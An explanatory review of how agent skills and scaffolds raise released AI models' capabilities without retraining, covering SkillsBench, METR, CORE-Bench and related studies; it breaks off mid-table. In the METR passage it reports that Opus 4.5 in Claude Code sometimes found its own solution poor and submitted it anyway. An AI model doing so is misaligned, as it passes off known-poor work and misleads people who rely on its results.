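# Public agent skills and scaffolding improvements as sources of AI capability gains after release

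## What are agent skills, scaffolds and post-release uplift?

Post-release uplift is the rise in what an AI model can do after its developer releases it, with no change to the model. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds, and it is the expensive part. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The weights usually stay the same after release, but the ways people use the model keep changing.

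A model with fixed weights can still improve because its output also depends on its context, the text it is given. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Some changes to the context bring out an ability that the model already had but did not show, which researchers call elicitation. A familiar example is asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer to a sum. Other changes supply a fact that the model never learned in training. Both count as uplift, though much of the argument over skills is about which of the two is happening.

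Estimates of the uplift from better prompts and surrounding software go back to 2023. Agent skills, packages of instructions that a model loads when a task requires them, are newer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* on October 16, 2025, and published it as an open standard that December. By April 2026, the standard's own list of adopters, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, listed 33 products, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Microsoft documents how its own agent software loads the same files.

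### A flood count, with and without help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agent skills, includes a task like finding which river gauges in one American state recorded flooding last spring, and on how many days. The task uses readings from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

A model on its own can only produce text. It can describe a sensible method, but it has no gauge readings, and any counts it gives are guesses.

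To do better, the model needs tools, which are outside functions it can call, such as a command line or a web browser. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop over many steps. At each step, the model writes a request, such as a download command. Other software executes the request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. The software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and manages the context is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. A prompt is the text that steers the model, whether the user types it or the scaffold adds it. Even a crude scaffold lets the agent get the USGS readings. The agent then needs to know the height at which the river counts as being in flood at each station, and a different agency, the National Weather Service, keeps those figures. An agent that does not look there may make up its own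 cut-off and produce a table that looks tidy but is wrong.

An improved scaffold might pass full error messages back to the model, condense old steps when the context fills up, and have a second copy of the model check the result. The agent could then recover from failed downloads, and the checker might notice an implausible result, such as a river flooding every day of the year. These changes contain no information about rivers, so they would help just as much with a tax return or a broken website.

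The final setup keeps that scaffold and adds a skill. Agent Skills, the standard's website, defines a skill as a folder that contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and can also hold scripts and reference material. Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench nws-flood-thresholds* is a public copy of a skill that comes with the SkillsBench task. It gives the web address of a National Weather Service table covering thousands of gauges and identifies the column to use. It also lists faults in the table that general knowledge of hydrology would not reveal. The header row has 43 columns and the data rows have 44, so an agent that trims the wrong end reads every value under its neighbour's heading. The table holds the value −9999 where a station has no flood threshold. Any water level exceeds that, so a program that takes the number literally counts a flood on every day of the record. Station codes are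 eight-digit strings that can begin with a zero. A program that reads 04118105 as a number drops the zero, and the station no longer matches its own readings.

Other skills cover the other stages. Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench usgs-data-download* is for fetching the readings with an existing software package, and its *Skillsbench flood-detection* is for counting the flood days. Gauges report about every 15 minutes, and a daily average can miss a short peak, so the second skill uses each day's highest reading and counts the days when it reaches flood stage.

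None of these files contains the answer. Li and colleagues require a skill to provide expertise for a class of problems, and they reject skills that include a task's expected outputs or specific file names. They also audited the ten tasks that gained most from skills. One was the flood task, whose pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%, and they identified the named data source and the parsing quirk as the useful parts of its skill.

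The skills in that experiment were curated, meaning that people chose them for a class of task and gave the agent direct access to them. They are also public, because anyone can find and install them. Open Skill Index is a searchable public registry that shows, beside each skill, the command that copies its files to a user's machine. The labels "curated" and "public" therefore describe how a skill reaches the agent, and the contents may be identical. Gains measured with curated skills may not carry over to a person who has to search a registry first.

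### How a skill gets into the context

The sequence below follows the guide that Agent Skills publishes for people who build scaffolds.

At the start of a session, the scaffold searches a few known folders for subfolders containing a SKILL.md file. Each file begins with a short block of metadata giving the skill's name and description, followed by the instructions. The scaffold copies only the names and descriptions into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, or into the description of a special tool for loading skills. Each entry takes 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the flood thresholds skill, the model gets a name, a sentence about downloading flood stages from the National Weather Service, and a few hints about when to use the skill.

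The model then judges whether any entry in this catalogue fits the user's request. Most scaffolds rely on this judgement and do no keyword matching, although a user can also call up a skill by name. If a good skill has a vague description, the model may overlook it and never read its instructions. The guide advises leaving out any skill that has no description.

If an entry fits, the model calls a tool to read the file, which adds the full text of SKILL.md to the context. There it is ordinary text, like the user's question and the output of earlier commands. In a long session, scaffolds cut or summarise old text to make room. If the skill's instructions are lost this way, the agent continues without them and with no visible error, so the guide advises builders to exempt skill text from pruning.

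The agent opens or runs the folder's other files only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the model reads only when there is a form to fill in. A Python script extracts the form's fields. The agent runs the script and reads its output, so neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context. The flood skills above are simpler. Their code consists of short examples within the instructions, which the agent adapts into its own program.

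Anthropic calls this arrangement progressive disclosure, and its purpose is to save tokens. Li and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long. Loading twenty skills of that length at the start would take about 24,000 tokens, whereas loading only their catalogue entries takes one or two thousand.

### Skills among the known types of enhancement

Almost two years before the skill format appeared, Davidson and colleagues proposed the term "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model's performance after the initial training run. They sorted these techniques into five types. The last column of the table shows each type applied to the flood count.

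| Type | What people do | Example from the 2023 survey | In the flood count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teach a model to use outside programs | Toolformer, a model with a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | A command line and a web browser |
| Prompting | Change the input text | Showing a few solved problems; asking for step-by-step reasoning | A reminder to check that both heights are in feet |
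| Scaffolding | Write programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between its copies | Agents that hand sub-tasks to copies of themselves | The loop, the error messages, the copy that checks |
| Solution choice | Generate several answers and select one | A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem | Several separate counts, with a vote between them |
| Data | Produce more or better material for further training | Further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text | Further training on solved hydrology problems |

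The types overlap, as noted in the survey. For example, scaffolds often generate several candidate answers as well. The category is also wider than post-release uplift. Data enhancements and Toolformer both use fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that changes the model's weights, whereas a skill leaves the weights unchanged.

A skill does not fit in any single row of the table. The thresholds file is a prompt in the ordinary sense, since it is text that steers the model, while the script in the PDF skill is a tool. Both need scaffolding to find the folder, show the description, return the text and run the code. Li and colleagues describe a skill as "neither model weights nor an executable tool by itself" and note that it needs a compatible harness. They found that the same model with the same skills can do noticeably better in one harness than in another.

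Researchers have measured the two kinds of gain in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a plain model would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would. They caution that such an enhancement need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute, because it often helps in one domain while extra training helps nearly everywhere. Work on skills instead reports skill lift, which BenchFlow's public benchmark release, *SkillsBench v1.1*, defines as the score with skills minus the score of the same agent and model without them. An agent that passes 30% of tasks alone and 45% with skills has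 a lift of 15 percentage points. Converting that lift into a compute-equivalent gain would require estimating how much more training compute a plain model needs to pass 45%.

### Stored prompts or something new?

One view is that a skill is a stored prompt, so its gains belong with the scaffold gains already on record. The folder's contents end up either as text in the context or as a program the agent runs, and a user in 2023 could have pasted in the same text and installed the same program. The format adds a rule about what to load and when, and such rules are scaffolding. *Building an internal agent* describes an engineer who started with this doubt ("can we just use prompts and tools?") and later built skills into the internal agent at a company called Imprint. The change of mind does little to weaken the view, because one benefit the post credits to skills is better use of a limited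 context window, which is a function of scaffolding.

Holders of the stored-prompt view can add that Davidson and colleagues described most of the supposedly new traits before the skill format existed. The enhancements they surveyed were cheap enough for a wide range of people to make, and many served one domain, as with accounting software and a model that controls robotic chemistry equipment. They predicted that new enhancements would keep arriving and would combine with old ones. They also proposed a safety buffer, meaning that a developer's protective measures take effect before a model reaches the capability level that looks dangerous. If skills are simply the next batch of enhancements, the same buffer covers them, and a good enough scaffold should leave them little to add.

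People who hold the opposing view can accept this account of the mechanism. Their case rests on four claims about who writes skills, how they accumulate and what they contain.

A scaffold improves when its maintainers ship a new version, whereas a public skill collection grows without anyone coordinating the additions. Counts of public skills range from 57,000 to two million, depending on what they include. Because of this growth, a released model's abilities could rise in a week when no laboratory released anything. The gain would be small if most new skills duplicate existing ones, or if agents never find them.

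Skills and scaffolds also differ in who can write them. Building a scaffold takes programming, while a skill can be a page of plain text. Anthropic compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes independence from the scaffold part of its definition of a skill, since an author can write, test and revise one without touching the scaffold's code. A hydrologist could therefore contribute where previously only an engineer could. Careless and malicious authors can also write skills, and Anthropic advises users to install them only from sources they trust.

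The claim about narrow targets is that a better scaffold produces a modest gain on many tasks, whereas the thresholds skill produces a large gain on river-gauge tasks and none elsewhere. An average over a general benchmark would then hide how large the gain is and which tasks it affects. People who see skills as stored prompts reply that good prompts were often narrow too, and that collecting many of them doesn't make them something other than prompts.

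The most consequential claim about skills is that they supply specialist know-how. Anthropic writes in *Building agents with Skills* (2026) that agents "have intelligence and capabilities, but not always the expertise" for real work. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) write more bluntly in *@Skills* that a model knows what the world knows, and "a skill adds what it doesn't". They say a skill can contain distilled expertise, a service's instructions to agents for using its product, or a team's own procedures, which may never have appeared in any training data. If they are right, skill lift is more than elicitation, and no improvement to the agent loop would produce it. Both groups have an interest in the answer, because Anthropic invented the format and Yin and colleagues distribute a protocol for sharing skills.

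The flood count shows why the claim is hard to settle by inspection. The thresholds table is public, so a capable agent with web access could find it, count the columns and question a flood stage of −9999 feet. In that case the skill saved it some searching, and a better scaffold might have done the same. A later model might already know about the table, which would make the skill internalized and of no further use to that model. But no amount of searching would turn up a company's unwritten rule for which gauges to ignore. For any particular skill, then, the disagreement between the two views is about what the agent would have worked out without it, given a good scaffold and enough time.

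## How much have better prompts and scaffolds improved models after release?

Whether a skill adds anything to a good scaffold depends on what the scaffold achieves without it. Researchers' estimates of the effect of a good scaffold alone range from no detectable gain to almost double the score, and much of the difference comes from the baseline each team chose.

### Gains measured in training compute

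Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, to compare techniques that other people had tested on different benchmarks, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not the same improvement as a ten-point gain on a quiz. Assuming efficient training, C is the least training compute that could have produced the plain model's score, and C′ is the least that could have produced the improved score without the technique.

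C′, the training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced model's score, is hard to measure because usually nobody has trained such a model. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

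They could do this for one scaffold, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the model proposes several next moves. The scaffold tries them, for instance by running the model's code, and the model comments on what went wrong. The scaffold then scores the branches and continues from the promising ones. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. The training compute of the two models is not public, but common estimates are about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than a model trained with about ten times as much compute, so C′/C is above 10.

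LATS achieves its gain with up to 80 model calls where a plain prompt needs one. It generates five candidates at each of up to eight levels, and calls the model twice per candidate, once to write and once to reflect. The bound treats GPT-4 as GPT-3.5 with more compute. Davidson and colleagues define the gain relative to a family of similarly built models, and it is not obvious that these two belong to one family.

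Their other figure for LATS is much larger and much weaker. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. There Davidson and colleagues had no larger plain model to compare with, so they extrapolated. When each model simply received the question, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. They took this to mean that ten times the compute buys 15 points. LATS scored 71, and ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 32. The difference of 39 points is 39/15 = 2.6 steps of 15 points, and each step stands for a factor of ten:

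C′/C ≈ 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

A straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show whether the relationship is linear. Small errors also change the estimate a lot because they end up in an exponent. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points instead of 15, the same calculation would give about 90, and a lead of 10 points would give nearly 8,000. If GPT-4 took five times the compute of GPT-3.5 instead of ten, the answer would drop to about 66. The 15 points and the 39 points also come from different papers that prompted the models differently. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and rightly leave it out of their summary table.

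Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, usually for one-time compute below 1% of that used in the original training. These overall figures are somewhat too high for models with fixed weights, because the largest gains came from fine-tuning, including one above 3,900 for teaching a model to follow instructions. Among techniques that leave the weights alone, putting solved examples in the prompt had a gain of about 2 on two benchmarks and above 26 on another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a gain of about 9 on school mathematics problems. The survey had too little data to estimate gains for two other scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, so its overall result for scaffolding is based on LATS.

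The result is also specific to 2023, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the step-by-step estimate with more recent models. The measure fails where scaffolds matter most, because a bare language model of any size cannot operate a chemistry robot, so there is no C′ to estimate for a scaffold that lets it do so.

### METR's year of work on GPT-4

In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested the effect of better scaffolds by rebuilding four versions of its own, which roughly traced about a year of improvements. The first offered only a command line and a Python interpreter, with a short prompt. The second used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added browsing, file editing, image reading and tools for structured reasoning. The last generated eight possible actions at every step and used a reward model, trained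 on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them.

The researchers ran these agents on 195 tasks that they had kept out of all development work, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and rough estimation problems. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point more tokens no longer raised the score.

In the simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. This gain came from changing the model's weights, and it was about as large as the gain METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's year of work on the scaffold raised the June 2023 model's score from 30% to 38%. Both scores have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the increase was not statistically significant.

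METR listed reasons why its numbers could be too high or too low. It had kept some groups of tasks only after seeing that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least some of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. Its numbers could be too low because it left out obvious techniques and its tasks allowed only one submission. LATS and similar agents rely on submitting an answer, learning whether it is right, and trying again, so METR's test, the most careful of 2024, could not include the scaffold behind the largest estimate of 2023. That kind of feedback is available when fixing code against a set of tests but not when filing a tax return.

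METR also ran the same model in two well-known public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold, a plain loop.

### Larger gaps, and one missing gap

Since 2025, several teams have reported much bigger differences. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The best scaffold on the public leaderboard known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

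Pimpale and colleagues attribute the gap to two features of the winning scaffolds. They use more computing on each problem, and they often build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for locating the bug, writing a test and trying again. Scaffolds that carry knowledge of the task are close to being skills. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the difference between plain and tuned scaffolds was much smaller. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because people had put far less effort into tuning agents for it. If so, the 29 points partly reflect how much work had gone into SWE-bench Verified.

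OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends using SWE-bench Pro instead because the original is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one task in six overall, had tests that reject working solutions. Pimpale and colleagues graded both scaffolds with the same faulty tests, so bad grading alone cannot explain the 29-point gap. But that gap is a poor guide to how much a tuned scaffold would help on bugs it was not tuned for.

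A more striking case came in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard had tested every model in its own general scaffold, CORE-Agent. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, told the team that Anthropic's new Opus 4.5 model did far better when he ran it in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the team's check of this claim, along with scores for older models.

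| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team also found grading errors and, after correcting them, raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 95%. The increase from 78% to 95% came from the corrected grading, so the scaffold gain is the 36 points between 42% and 78%. The first column of the table shows that the newer Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so anyone with only those results would have concluded that the new model was worse at this work.

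Two months later, METR tested the same model in the same product and found no gain over its own simple scaffold. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (by the time a skilled person needs) that an agent completes half the time. A METR researcher compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in METR's plain ReAct loop. The researcher also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes one. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

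The researcher suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens and raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. The transcripts gave some hints of why the products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes reached the last step of its to-do list, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are designed for a person to check on the work, but METR's tasks have no user.

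The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the change in what AI could do for software engineers between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and faults METR for not testing them. A reply under the post points out that METR had tested them. The post could still be right about where the change came from, because METR's tests measure only how often the model succeeds unsupervised. A tool can make an engineer much faster by being pleasant to supervise without raising that success rate.

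In the most carefully planned comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026), Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, and the third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out in a fresh context.

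On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with the rater, a gap of 28 points and the largest in the study. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 varied by 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.

Two problems weaken the study's headline gap of 28 points. First, a fault in the connection to Anthropic's web-fetching service broke many of the Claude runs. That figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the scaffold's design, but it may also remove some of the questions that needed the most browsing. Second, the scaffolds had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same ones, but the ReAct scaffold kept its standard set, with a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a web search function and an editor. Any comparison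 with ReAct therefore reflects differences in both the loop's design and the tools.

Comparing the two scaffolds with identical tools isolates the effect of the loop. Opus 4.7 had nearly the same advantage over ReAct with both, so almost all of its 28-point gain appears in the comparison with ReAct, which cannot separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools. The loop alone does matter for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in the study, got only 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to write a plan and then follow it, clearly less than with the rater and the same tools. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a separate planning step may have helped more than it would in ordinary use.

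### Why the estimates disagree

Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench but produced no gain at METR. The tasks differ, but so do the baseline scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code replaced a scaffold whose detailed instructions may have been holding the model back, while at METR it replaced a loop that already worked well. The size of a scaffold gain therefore depends on the baseline scaffold, which researchers are free to choose.

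The gains are largest when the baseline has no scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The scaffolds raised its score by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. The gains are smaller when the baseline is a minimal but working agent. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compares a scaffold improved by automatic search with the very simple mini-SWE-agent, without changing any weights. Across six settings, the improved scaffold averaged 78.1% and mini-SWE-agent averaged 68.6%.

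A model often performs about equally well in different mature scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, each on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Inkling still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

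The 0.3% of variance understates how much the choice of scaffold can matter. Each run either passes or fails, and most of the variation in outcomes comes from task difficulty or luck. If one scaffold passed 46.5% of runs and another 53.5%, the 7-point difference would explain only about half a percent of the variance, but it would matter to a company choosing between them. The figure does rule out a general effect as large as the one on CORE-Bench.

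How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On SWE-bench Pro, where an agent repairs a reported problem in an existing project, OpenCode's advantage for the Qwen models shrank from 6 points with the weakest to under 3 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models, because the older ones could not make use of its extra features. *A²E* (2026) compares nine scaffolds around a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and their ranking changed from one benchmark to the next.

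The gain from a scaffold also depends on how well it fits the model. The CORE-Bench team guessed that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that low-level instructions written for weaker models get in the way of stronger ones. Some engineers who build such systems report the same problem. One interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that safeguards written for an early model "turned into shackles" once a better one arrived. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither product was consistently better across them. The effect also varied by scientific field. If this is the usual pattern, the uplift from Claude Code depends on the model and the kind of work, and it can be negative.

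Part of the apparent gain from a better scaffold comes from using more computing per answer, as with the 80 calls of LATS. A fair test would give the plain model the same amount of computing, for instance by allowing it several attempts. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which a scaffold's advantage vanished under that condition or against other simple baselines. It also raises the possibility that a scaffold only helps a model finish within its token limit and give its answer in a form that the grader can read. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting from the measured gain the portion that comes from fitting the scaffold to the test tasks and the portion that extra computing would have produced anyway. The remainder is an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks.

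A tuned scaffold may let a model solve new problems, or only solve its usual ones more reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests this by giving an agent several attempts and counting the tasks it solves at least once. A scaffold that only makes success more frequent raises the score on a single attempt but adds nothing when the agent has many. In one comparison, the tuned scaffold did better on the first attempt but left the agent less able to solve the harder problems than the original scaffold did. The count over many attempts is the better measure of what a determined user could get a released model to do, but almost all of the results above are single-attempt scores.

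Some of the disagreement is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a customer-service benchmark. With 15 tasks per test, that is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences within a model was statistically significant.

### Diminishing returns

If the gain from a better scaffold depends on the starting point, each further improvement will probably bring less. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *Harness Engineering*, after reading the source code of eleven coding agents. They propose that, for a fixed model and kind of task, success starts at zero, because a model without a loop or tools cannot act. It then rises steeply with the first few additions, such as a command line and a way to edit files, before flattening. Beyond that point,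 they expect more work on the scaffold to improve safety, convenience and cost, with little effect on the number of tasks solved.

They propose this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their evidence is that mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, has a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, in the same range as products thousands of times its size. Developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different dates, and the benchmark has been discredited. They write that a proper test would require fixing the model and the tasks, choosing a measure of complexity, and looking for the simplest scaffold that reaches a given success rate.

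Hu and colleagues come closest to such a test, though they had a different aim. They built NanoHarness by adding a few parts to mini-SWE-agent, including file tools, a to-do list, specialised sub-agents and some loadable skills. They then ran NanoHarness and two full products on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Scaffold | Score with Qwen3.7-Max | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
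| NanoHarness | 50.25 | 51.35 |
| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 |

For both models, the small set of additions brings 6 or 7 points, and the full products bring 1 or 2 more. This matches the curve Barbaste and colleagues drew, with a steep early gain that then levels off. But the choice of additions matters. When Hu and colleagues added only compression of old context, a standard feature of commercial scaffolds, the two models' scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded requirements that the agent needed later. The most useful single part was a set of sub-agents designed for this benchmark, so some of the early gain may come from knowledge of the task that a general scaffold would not have.

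People often confuse this hypothesis with another one, that scaffolds matter less as models improve. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Hu and colleagues report that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, switching from mini-SWE-agent to a larger scaffold, OpenHands, raised the score by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their DeepSeek results, the OpenCode scaffold helped the weakest model little, the middle ones more, and the strongest hardly at all (34.3% with it and 33.7% without). The ProgramBench results are evidence against the second claim.

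Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With broken runs excluded, the prediction held for the Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. It failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which reviews this literature, treats the question as contested.

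These results are compatible if a scaffold helps most on tasks near the limit of what the model can do, since easy tasks need no help and impossible ones don't benefit from it. A stronger model would then gain less from a scaffold on last year's benchmark and more on the next one. This is a conjecture, but it fits Hu and colleagues' results on both kinds of task and Starace's on both levels of difficulty. There is also a theoretical argument that the benefit need not disappear. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a setting in which a model can carry out each step of a scaffold's procedure but provably cannot represent the whole procedure in one pass.

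### One model, followed over time

Nearly all of these studies compare different scaffolds at a single point in time. The gaps they find equal post-release uplift only if users had the weaker scaffold when the model came out and the stronger one later, which is often not the case. Claude Code was already available when Opus 4.5 was released, so the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench was not a post-release gain for users who started with Claude Code. Measuring uplift directly requires running the same model in successive versions of a scaffold.

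METR's 2024 study compared four versions this way and found an uncertain gain of 8 points from a year's work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in much finer steps, testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every release ran the same locally hosted Qwen model and attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

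The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and moved between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use rose from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The scaffold's initial prompt had grown by about 8%, and the newer releases went through 18% more rounds with the model, resending the whole conversation each time. Releases that consisted mostly of new features tended to solve more tasks. Changes to how the scaffold passes information to the model and manages context made things worse more often than other changes did. Every harmful change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced had passed the project's automatic checks, which test whether the code works but don't measure how well the agent performs.

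This is the best direct evidence on uplift from a scaffold over time, but it covers only one product and one medium-sized model. With 50 tasks, an improvement of two or three points would be too small to detect. The researchers stopped each run after ten minutes, which may disadvantage later releases that take more steps. Qwen Code also began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even its earliest release was a developed scaffold, and the whole series would fall on the flat part of the curve that Barbaste and colleagues propose.

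*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that only answers questions about sports data and revises itself from its own failures. Its developers graded 30 successive versions on one fixed test set, mostly for accuracy, clarity and faithfulness to the data. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. If the underlying model stayed the same throughout, that is an uplift of almost 11 points. Some of the gain may come from fitting the test set, which *Harness-Delta Attribution* would subtract first. But unlike Qwen Code's revisions, each of these targeted a recent failure in one narrow kind of work. The revisions changed the prompts and the system's skills together, so the gain cannot be divided between them.

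## Do skills add more than a better scaffold on the same tasks?

SkillsBench tested three models on the same tasks in two scaffolds, with and without skills. For all three, skills added at least three times as much as a change of scaffold. However, one team found a difference between scaffolds about as large as the gain from skills for one of its models, and a test of ordinary software skills found almost no gain. Most studies of scaffolds use different tasks from studies of skills, so a 36-point gain from Claude Code on CORE-Bench and a 67-point gain from skills on the flood count don't show which adds more.

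### How SkillsBench works

Li and colleagues kept 87 of the 400 tasks that 142 contributors submitted for the June 2026 version. The 87 tasks span eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. All but six would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task comes as a sealed software environment with written instructions, data files and a script that checks the result. Contributors had to supply a reference solution for each task that passes every check, which proves that it is solvable.

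Agents attempt each task both with and without a folder of curated skills in the environment, usually one to three skills. The instructions are the same either way and never mention skills. A script then checks the work, and an attempt passes only if every check succeeds. No person or model grades the attempts.

Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills, with three attempts per task in each condition. This came to 9,396 runs. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pair improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands scaffold.

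They also report a normalized gain, a measure from research on physics teaching, because a model that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Normalized gain is the share of former failures that the skills turned into passes. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, gaining 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, for a normalized gain of 32.6%. Grok 4.3 gained more points, 18.8, but it started from 22.8%, so its normalized gain is only 24.4%. The average normalized gain across the 18 pairs is 25.5%.

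### Changing the scaffold or adding skills

Three of the models ran in two scaffolds each: OpenHands, and the coding agent made by the model's own developer.

| Model | Scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
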